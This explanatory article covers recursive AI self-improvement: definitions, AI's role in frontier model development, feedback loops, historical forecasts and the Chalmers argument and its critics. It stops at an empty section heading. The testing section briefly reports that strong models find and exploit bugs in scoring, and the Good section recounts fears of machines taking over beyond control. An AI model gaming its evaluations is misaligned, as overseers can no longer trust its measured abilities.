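# Runaway AI Self-Improvement: The Scenarios, the Evidence and What Developers Have Promised

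## What runaway self-improvement means and where AI enters AI development

Runaway AI self-improvement is the possibility that AI systems take over so much of the work of building AI that each better system speeds up the research that produces the next. Each round of improvement may then arrive sooner than the last. The British mathematician I. J. Good published the argument in 1965, and it remained a thought experiment for decades. It has become a practical question because AI companies now use their own models to build AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Most of the experts there agreed that an extreme outcome is possible, but they disagreed widely about how likely it is.

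Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build still better ones, with or without humans taking part. Some definitions are narrower. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), reserve the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon taper off. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2026), collects six decades of usage and quotes Clark elsewhere distinguishing a "maximalist" RSI from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies merely see their productivity compound. Depending on the definition it picks, a company can truthfully announce that RSI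 has begun or that it has not. Researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave up RSI as a technical term because it caused so much confusion.

The word "self" is also misleading. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses it only to mean that the process acts on itself. No single program has to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, humans, automatic graders and computers, so long as the improvements from one round add to the capacity for the next. Many improvements don't meet that condition. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes improving a product from improving the research process. An AI agent that makes a training program cheaper to run has improved a product, but the process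 that found the saving may work no better than before. A model that polishes its own answers also doesn't become better at building models by doing so, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, separates such bounded self-refinement from the open-ended kind.

An intelligence explosion, one possible result of RSI, is a sharp, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. It is software-driven if better algorithms, data and code are enough to produce it without more or better chips. Many writers call the same prospect "the singularity". In futurism, that word means a point at which people can no longer predict or control technological change. In mathematics, it means a curve that reaches infinity at a finite time, which an intelligence explosion does not require.

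### Four claims that often run together

The most modest claim about AI in AI research is that it helps human researchers work faster. The usual measure is uplift, meaning how many times faster a researcher works with AI than without it. Uplift does not translate directly into faster AI progress, because a programmer who writes an experiment's code in a third of the time may still wait just as long for available chips to run it on.

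Full automation is the much bigger claim that AI systems do all of the research and engineering. AI research automation, the share of that work which AI systems do themselves, can rise a long way before it reaches that point, and even "without humans" can describe several situations. The first milestone set by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whose milestones Cunningham includes in the survey, is when AI systems can just barely keep a field going alone. At a later milestone, removing the AI systems would slow the field more than removing the people would. Later still, removing the people would raise output.

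Progress is accelerating when the rate of improvement keeps rising. If a laboratory triples its pace and then stays there, its progress is faster but no longer accelerating. Automation and acceleration can each happen without the other. AI systems might do all the research and still slow down because good ideas become too hard to find, or they might speed up progress for years while humans keep choosing the direction. METR therefore asks whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating even if human labour, training computation and other outside inputs stop growing.

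Superintelligence refers to an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field, however quickly it arrives. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition: a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. They also describe routes other than RSI, including sheer scale and large collectives of cooperating AI systems. A fully automated AI laboratory would not necessarily produce superintelligence. At the CSET workshop, some participants found it self-evident that an AI system good enough to do AI research would succeed at much else. Others expected that AI would first need costly data collection and slow trial and error in each new field.

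### How a frontier model is made

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Toner and colleagues divide the technical work at these companies roughly in two. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide how to allocate computing power, while research engineers write the code, keep the experiments running and build the datasets. AI systems have taken on more of the engineering than the research, and they now write most of the code at these companies.

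A new model begins with ideas, such as a change to the network's design, a better way to select training text, or a trick that saves memory. AI systems can propose hypotheses and help rank them. Judging which goals to pursue is harder for them, and Anthropic reported that its model Claude still fell well short of skilled humans at this. In the May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Clark wrote that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas. That may already be out of date, since Genewein and colleagues list a new proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, among recent AI achievements. But a computer can check a proof, while a laboratory has no such way to check which line of research will succeed next year. Clark also doubted that radical ideas matter as much as people suppose. Inventions like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models,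 are rare, and the field mostly advances when people make something bigger, see what breaks, and fix it.

Developers try out ideas on small models first, because a full-size run costs too much to use on an untested idea. AI systems are strongest at running these experiments, which involves writing the code, launching the job, noticing when it crashes and interpreting the results. They also write kernels, the low-level routines that map a calculation onto a particular chip. A faster kernel gets more training out of the same hardware. Kernels suit AI unusually well because it is easy to check whether a new one works and how fast it runs. Less clear-cut problems remain difficult. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced humans can solve in hours or days.

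AI also helps create and process the data and environments used to train models. An environment is a practice task, such as fixing a piece of broken software, with an automatic way to score the answer. Language models filter training text and grade solutions on a massive scale, and an employee of one developer told the CSET workshop about generating around a thousand new environments with internal AI tools. Genewein and colleagues treat this as a form of RSI that can leave the model's design unchanged. One generation of models uses computing power to work out good answers, and the next learns from them. The method needs a way to pick out the good answers, because repeated naive training on a model's own output can make models stagnate or get worse.

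The next step is the large training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers, sometimes for three months or more. AI systems write software for the run and help keep it running. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, and it traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, where a person would normally have needed two or three days. But a larger AI workforce cannot speed up the computation once a run is under way, so it can reduce computing time only by finding a method that needs less computation before the run starts.

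Post-training, the training that follows the main run, turns the raw model into a useful one. In reinforcement learning, one form of post-training, the model attempts many tasks, automatic checks or other models score the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. AI agents can also carry out small fine-tuning projects from start to finish, though they did worse than human teams in the tests Clark described. Post-training matters to the argument about speed because developers can repeat it on the same underlying model without waiting months for a new one.

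Finally, developers test the model's abilities, including dangerous ones, and decide whether to deploy it. AI systems help write the tests, grade the answers and review the code. Testing gets harder as models improve, because strong AI systems quickly reach top scores on a fixed set of tests, or find and exploit bugs in the scoring. Genewein and colleagues know of no practical way to measure general ability above the human level. Without such a measure, a developer could mistake a model that has learned to score well for one that has become more capable, and then give it the next round of research.

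### Three feedback loops

AI companies often use a finished model internally before releasing it to the public, and this completes the software loop. Better algorithms, data and code let the same chips run more AI researchers or train more capable ones, which then look for further improvements. Frontier developers employ thousands of human researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's computing power could already sustain the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, provided that expert-level systems need about as much computing power to run as today's models.

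In the chip-design loop, AI systems help design better chips, which later AI systems run on. AI already assists with chip design, but a new design brings no benefit until factories have made the chips and data centres have installed them. In the chip-production loop, AI systems, eventually with robots, would also help build and run the factories, so that the number of chips grows along with their quality. Income from selling AI services strengthens this loop by paying for construction.

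The software loop is the fastest because a company can put an improved AI system back to work almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Ord calls the time one loop takes the generation time, and treats it as decisive for how explosive progress can become. The slower loops still matter. Total AI progress is often expressed as effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, and software improves only the algorithms. If existing chips become the limit, only better chips or more of them can raise that limit.

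Engineers have long used computers to design better computers. Chan and colleagues argue that AI is different because earlier tools left most of the work to people. AI systems could take on a growing share of that work, and each software advance would then speed up more of the process that produces the next one.

### Four possible courses

A feedback loop can be too weak to run away. In the mildest scenario, AI systems speed up research for a while by taking over routine work and helping laboratories get through their backlog of promising ideas, but the remaining ideas are harder and the pace drops back. Toner and colleagues call a version of this the "fizzle", in which research becomes more and more automated, but each round improves AI too little to drive the next, and abilities level off early.

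Progress could instead settle at a steady but higher rate. This might happen because humans still do some part of the work, and that part limits how fast the rest can go. It might also happen because each time AI takes over one activity, researchers discover that further progress requires another that AI cannot yet do. Progress might still be very rapid, and people would remain central to it.

A third course is acceleration that stops at a limit. The rounds grow shorter or the gains grow larger until, for example, chips run short or the generation time cannot shrink any further. In an explosion the limit is much further off, so AI systems gain much more ability before growth levels off. They multiply research productivity tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold, and human involvement falls towards zero. Even this growth would end, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a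 real quantity to reach infinity.

All four could look much alike at the start. Toner and colleagues illustrate how one fact can support opposite forecasts with the trouble AI models had operating a mouse and keyboard in 2025. Someone expecting slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame the software around the model and predict a sudden leap once better tools arrived.

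### The frictions that decide between them

Governments or companies might slow AI research on purpose. Otherwise, the course of self-improvement depends mainly on diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that simply take time. METR finds no overwhelming evidence that any such obstacle would stop an acceleration, and it cannot rule out a long and rapid one.

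Diminishing returns set in because researchers find the easy improvements first. Adding researchers also produces less than proportional gains, because they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. In the software loop, each improvement also enlarges the AI workforce, which can offset these effects. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the next discovery.

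Computing power is scarce because AI systems that do research need chips both to run themselves and to run their experiments. If only near-full-size tests reveal what works in a frontier model, a million AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips. If small tests are reliable guides, the same chips can support much more research. Data can also run short, since the supply of human writing grows slowly. But in mathematics and programming, models can produce their own attempts and learn from the ones that pass a check. AI research offers many such checks, while biology offers fewer and its laboratory experiments can't be hurried.

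Tasks that are hard to automate limit how much AI can speed up a whole job. If AI systems reduce nine-tenths of the work to no time at all but the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the job goes at most ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already met a mild case, in which Claude produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Such bottlenecks may be temporary, because faster progress also means that AI systems can do the remaining work sooner. But the work AI has taken over so far may also have been the easiest to specify and check, in which case the rest could be harder to automate.

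Some steps take time no matter how many researchers are available. A training run can last months, many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and a chip factory takes years to build. Developers can avoid long training runs through repeated post-training or through more efficient training methods, which need less computation to reach a given level of ability. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far either approach can go.

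## Where the singularity hypotheses came from, 1965 to 2008

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which started the discussion, takes no account of such delays. It opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, it could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

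Quotations often stop there, but Good's sentence continues with a condition: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that this implies people would not know how to control the machine unless it told them. Good had already described the explosion in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), writing that it might end in utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled it. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good suspected that "survival" in the famous opening line should read "extinction". By then, Good thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

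Good thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. His guess that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up much better as a description of where AI was heading. His argument gives no reason to think that each round of improvement would be quick, or that improvements would not become harder to find. Later philosophers, including David Chalmers, reformulated it with explicit premises.

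### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of machine learning, quantified the feedback in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The paper sets out a series of milestones that starts with a general theory of problem solving, passes through a machine that can usefully work on improving itself, and ends with machines many times as capable as the whole community of computer scientists. The general theory was the bottleneck, and Solomonoff thought it could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years. Early attempts at self-improvement had gone badly. Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering useful rules of thumb, did well in several fields but could not find good rules for its own operation.

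The model starts once artificial researchers exist. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human community counting as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, starting at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on AI computers, and *R* = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price buys the equivalent of the entire human community. Then:

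dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

In words, money buys artificial researchers, and it buys more of them as computers get cheaper. The researchers in turn improve computers by a yearly percentage that rises in proportion to their number. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that the human community alone doubles computing power per dollar every four years. When there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, the doubling takes two years. Together the equations give:

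dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time, which is a mathematical singularity. This takes 4.6 years if *R* is 1, about 11 years if *R* is 0.1 and 21.5 years if *R* is 0.01. Cutting spending to a hundredth therefore delays the singularity by only about 17 years.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that the price would fall a thousandfold in forty years. Ten thousand such machines would then cost $100 million in 2025, and spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" around 2036. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and predicted growth of at least a hundredfold over those 11 years.

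Even that depends on the generous assumption that a research community of fixed size keeps improving computers by the same percentage every year, forever, so ideas never get harder to find. The model also leaves no time for building factories. But Ord notes that Solomonoff, and later the roboticist Hans Moravec, had already modeled better technology as directly enlarging the AI workforce, an idea central to recent economic models of AI progress.

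### Vinge's horizon

The word "singularity" has a separate origin. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann said that accelerating technology was approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought that von Neumann was thinking of ordinary technological progress. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge argued that the essential thing was the creation of minds greater than human ones, at which point people would have to discard their models of the future.

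Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the estimate largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Besides AI, he described three other possible routes: computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain.

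Vinge also expected a runaway, in which superhuman minds create still greater ones in less and less time. But he based his claim about prediction on a separate argument. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weakly" superhuman, and thought most speculation stopped there. A strongly superhuman mind would be different in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years of dog time would probably not arrive at any human insight, and people might be just as unable to reach the insights of a strongly superhuman mind.

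Unusually for a forecaster, Vinge described what would happen if his prediction failed. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers believed, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex chip design. Machines would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up".

### Forecasts from hardware

Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing power a mind needs. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Robot vision programs needed about a billion instructions per second to match the retina's detection of edges and motion. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions per second. Moravec projected that cheap machines would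 reach that level in the 2020s if progress continued at the existing rate.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts how the estimate of the computing power needed for human-level AI changed. In 1974 it was one trillion operations per second, which an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme might have achieved in ten years. By the mid-1980s it was ten trillion, expected in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030. The later estimate was 100 trillion, in a $1,000 computer by about 2030. The date barely moved after the 1980s, despite the tenfold increase in the estimate, because computing costs had started to fall faster.

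These dates are for hardware. They imply dates for human-level AI only if AI performance improves about as fast as researchers get better computers, as Moravec believed. In the 1970s John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, thought instead that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the broadest claim. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that every evolutionary process, including technology, speeds up because it uses the products of one stage to create the next. Each technology follows an S-curve of slow growth, fast growth and then a plateau. Before the plateau stops progress, a new technology takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. By his count, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by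 2001. He predicted that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the 2001 rate.

Kurzweil used these trends to predict that a thousand dollars would buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023, and that of the whole human race around 2049. The 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* put human-level AI at 2029 and the singularity at 2045. Kurzweil acknowledged that the right hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and expected researchers to get the software by scanning and copying the brain, which is not how today's language models were developed.

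Kurzweil's mathematics also differs from Solomonoff's. Kurzweil assumed that each unit of computing adds a fixed amount to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, whereas Solomonoff assumed that each researcher adds a fixed percentage to computing power. Kurzweil's assumption produces exponential growth, while Solomonoff's produces growth that reaches infinity. Kurzweil then let spending on computers grow exponentially too, so the growth rate itself rises but never becomes infinite. His singularity is a period when progress looks vertical to people who have not enhanced their own minds.

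### Seed AI and the three meanings of "singularity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, took up Good's argument and proposed around 2001 that the explosion could start with a "seed AI", a program designed from the start to understand, modify and improve itself. It could begin well below human level at most things, as long as it was good enough at improving itself to keep going. Ord traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's writing from 2001.

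By then people were using "singularity" for several different ideas. Yudkowsky separated three of them in an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which he had co-founded. Accelerating change, Kurzweil's idea, is the claim that advances in technology speed up further advances. In its strong form, this progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. The event horizon is Vinge's claim that nobody can predict a world shaped by minds smarter than ours. The intelligence explosion, which Good proposed and Yudkowsky defended, is the claim that smarter minds will make still smarter minds. In its strong form, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction.

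The modest versions support one another, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. The century of falling computing costs that Kurzweil charted is good evidence of accelerating change in computing, but human engineers produced that progress, so it cannot establish that AI systems could continue it without them. Nor does it suggest that the future is unknowable, since Kurzweil used the same curves to make predictions half a century ahead.

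The argument for an event horizon is that people cannot predict exactly what a smarter mind will do, just as a person would have to play chess as well as a program does to know exactly where it will move. This would be equally true if superhuman minds took two centuries to arrive, so the argument gives no information about the speed of progress. The unpredictability is also limited, because a spectator who cannot guess the program's next move can still be confident that it will win.

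Evidence for an intelligence explosion has to show how much each improvement in AI adds to the ability to find the next. Falling chip prices do not show this, since they could continue for decades without an explosion, and a software-driven explosion could in principle come after they had stopped.

The strong versions of these hypotheses contradict each other. Someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the new minds won't speed up those trends, which contradicts the intelligence explosion hypothesis. They are also predicting what those minds will achieve, which is impossible under the event horizon hypothesis.

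### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated what would happen if AI started to accelerate its own progress. They argued on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog to which both contributed, mainly about whether one project could leave the rest of the world behind or growth would speed up across a whole economy of competing firms. Hanson also thought growth could be very fast, and that machine intelligence might eventually make the world economy double in weeks or months.

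Hanson argued from economic history. Farming and industry each made growth far faster, yet no single farm or factory took over the world, because other people copied the new methods or traded for their products. Innovation mostly consists of many small improvements in particular fields. A capable AI would need a vast amount of knowledge, and Hanson doubted that one team could assemble it alone while everyone else made no progress. Firms would do better by specialising and buying parts from one another. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s built computer tools, including the mouse, partly to make its own researchers better at building tools. The tools did help the researchers build better ones, but the laboratory did not outgrow the rest of the world.

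Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had left Engelbart's brain unchanged, and that throughout economic history human brains of roughly fixed ability had done the inventing. An AI that could improve its own ability to do research would break that pattern. He also pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain had given humans powers that chimpanzees cannot approach, with no sign that each step was becoming harder. He argued that self-improvement, like a chain reaction, has a threshold, and that a project only slightly ahead of its rivals might cross it first and gain an overwhelming lead before they could respond. Rivals could not necessarily borrow its improvements, because parts of one AI might be useless inside another with a different design. On this view, a small team with the right insights could gain such a lead.

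So far, Hanson has been closer to right about who builds advanced AI and what they build it from. Several large companies with similar abilities build the frontier models, using vast computing power and huge quantities of human writing. Ideas spread as researchers publish and change employers, and customers pay for much of the development. No small team has built a seed AI that overtook everyone else by rewriting itself.

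Some of Hanson's other predictions have been less accurate. He thought that emulating human brains on computers was the more likely route to human-level machines, but no one has emulated a human brain. AI did need a great deal of knowledge, but developers did not have to assemble it piece by piece or buy it from specialists, because models learn it from data through one general training method. A single model can then write software, translate and prove theorems. This is closer to Yudkowsky's emphasis on general ability than to Hanson's economy of interchangeable parts.

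The central disagreement, however, was about what happens once AI systems can sustain the research themselves, which can't be settled by evidence from a period when humans still direct it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later reframed this as a question about the returns from using intelligence to make more intelligence, and called it an open problem. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival only a few months behind. A three-month lead is a quarter of a generation if each generation of AI takes a year to build, but three generations if each takes a month. Whether the rival could still catch up would depend on how quickly the leader's methods leaked out and how many chips each side had.

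## The philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion and the objections to it

Good's argument is only a few sentences long, and academic philosophers mostly ignored it for more than forty years. David Chalmers (2010), a philosopher known mainly for work on consciousness, restated it as numbered premises in *The Singularity*, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not any quantity reaches infinity.

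The premises use three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
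4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to every line of the argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Lacking that ability doesn't count as a defeater, so the argument can still turn out to be wrong. The time scales are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades.

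The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained, in an article for the IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but its definition of AI++ relies on the difference in intelligence between a human and a mouse, which nobody has a unit to measure.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behavior. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do so faster. Some philosophers deny that a machine could really understand anything. Chalmers sets that dispute aside by judging intelligence only by what a system does, since a machine with superintelligent outputs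 would change the world just as much even if it understood nothing.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because nobody can improve the method to get geniuses. Copying a brain isn't extendible either, because a more faithful copy is no smarter than the original. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible. Developers built today's systems with machine learning and keep improving the method, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

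### The repeated step

The third premise repeats Good's step. If each new machine is more intelligent than its maker by at least some fixed ratio, enough generations will lead to superintelligence.

The argument for an intelligence explosion only works if more intelligence brings at least proportionally more ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, and considers it the argument's most crucial assumption and perhaps the most promising one to attack. It only needs to hold for one type of AI over perhaps a hundred rounds of improvement.

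Chalmers says the argument might fail if a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares that case with two others, all starting from an intelligence level of 100.

| Round | Gain stays at 10% | Gain starts at 10% and halves each round | Gain starts at 100% and shrinks by a tenth each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 200 |
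| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 380 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 | 688 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 | about 14,100 |
| 50 | about 11,700 | 121.4 | about 331,000 |
| Final limit | none | 121.4 | about 349,000 |

When each gain is half the previous one, self-improvement never stops, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. The gains in the last column also shrink every round, yet they raise the total to a limit of about 3,500 times the starting level. Diminishing returns therefore don't refute the argument on their own. The outcome depends on how large the first gains are and how quickly later gains shrink, and nobody can work out either number from the definition of intelligence.

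The time each round takes is separate from how much intelligence it adds. Chalmers imagines a machine that needs two years of its own thinking time to produce a successor twice as fast as itself. Because each machine thinks twice as fast as the last, the rounds take two years, then one year, then six months, and an infinite number of them fit into four years. If each round also adds 10% to intelligence, intelligence would pass every finite level within those four years if the laws of physics allowed it. If the gains instead halve each round, the machine at the end of the four years is about 21% more intelligent than the first, though vastly faster. Chalmers thinks that even a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

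Chalmers offers thin evidence for proportionality, mainly that Alan Turing, whose design abilities were not so far above an average person's, helped to create the computer, while the average person creates nothing comparable. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two objections that seem right. Turing worked before anyone had made the easy discoveries in computing, so his example is weak evidence about the fiftieth round of self-improvement. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent and still designed no computers. In his 2012 reply, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on the original paper and expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

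### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) took up the neglected question of what return an AI gets from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. He illustrated the possible answers with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1.

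Fermi's reactor had a neutron multiplication factor, *k*, of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. If all of them had come out at once, the same *k* would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's worry about AI likewise requires that each improvement yield a high enough return and that the AI be able to use it immediately, for example by rewriting its own software, without waiting for a new chip factory.

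*k* would be below 1 if steady gains required exponentially more effort. Suppose that *w* units of work improve an AI by the logarithm of *w*, and that the AI adds this improvement to the *w* units in its next effort. With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first improvement is 6.908, and the second and third are both 6.915. A *k* slightly above 1 would look like the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for a long time. As in the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution to illustrate a much higher *k*. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the comparable step before it.

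Yudkowsky also listed evidence on the other side. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power to keep raising its rating by equal steps. But better chess software had raised ratings even on weaker hardware. IBM's Deep Blue was rated about 2,700, and a later program reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. Yudkowsky concluded that no general law covers all these cases, and that choosing a favorite historical curve as the precedent for AI proves nothing. He asked both sides to write down their assumed growth curves and say which past observations would rule them out.

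Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put the question as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Suppose a system does all the work of improving itself, and its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, where *k* is a constant, and growth is exponential, though possibly slow. In Bostrom's more dramatic model, recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

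Bostrom took the 1/*I* from the history of computing. If a constant design effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the last for the same effort, so the effort needed to add each unit falls in inverse proportion to capacity. If the system then starts to contribute as much design effort as its human engineers, who carry on as before, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months.

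Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. The research needed to keep chips on their doubling schedule rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* also finds the case for falling recalcitrance ambiguous, partly because technology outside the computing industry was improving too.

But the eighteenfold rise weakens the case for an intelligence explosion less than Thorstad suggests, because it measures effort per doubling, whereas recalcitrance is effort per unit. A late doubling took eighteen times the effort of an early one but added around a million times as many transistors. The effort per added transistor therefore fell steeply enough for Bostrom's model to produce runaway growth if transistor counts measured intelligence. Thorstad's stronger point is that they don't. The number of transistors on a chip grew 33-million-fold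 in fifty years, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, the software engineer who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued that the idea rests on a misunderstanding of both intelligence and self-improving systems. On intelligence, Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. In Chollet's view, intelligence is specialized for being a particular kind of thing, such as an octopus or a human, so there is no general ability that a machine could have more of.

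Yudkowsky replied to Chollet's essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The "no free lunch" theorem that Chollet cites is true, but "all possible problems" consists almost entirely of random noise, and the real world has patterns. Yudkowsky illustrates this with ways of predicting coin flips. One method always gives heads a 73% chance, and works only for a coin with that bias. An eighteenth-century rule estimates the chance of heads as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails, and soon does well with a coin of any bias. A person can also notice that the flips repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails. Each method handles more kinds of sequence than the one before it, which is all "more general" has to mean. Chollet's objection therefore fails here as a challenge to the argument's logic.

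A more modest objection is harder to dismiss. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, rejects the view that AI advances along a single scale from narrow ability to human level to superintelligence. It builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which are superhuman at some things and far below humans at others, a fair description of AI systems so far.

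But Chalmers had already shown that the argument doesn't depend on the concept of intelligence. Take any measurable ability *G*, such as programming, and let *G*′ be the highest level of *G* that a system can build into another system. The explosion requires two conditions. People must be able to build something with more *G* than they have, and a system with, say, 10% more *G* must have at least 10% more *G*′. If the first machine has δ times the human level, the *n*th has at least δ to the power *n* times that level. At 10% a round, it takes 49 rounds to multiply programming ability by a hundred.

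This version of the argument doesn't guarantee that anything else improves along with programming. Chalmers expects science to benefit more than wisdom or happiness, but calls the strength of such links an open question. So even if intelligence is many separate abilities, an explosion could still happen in some of them. Researchers can test successive models to find out which abilities improve together.

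### What the "self" is

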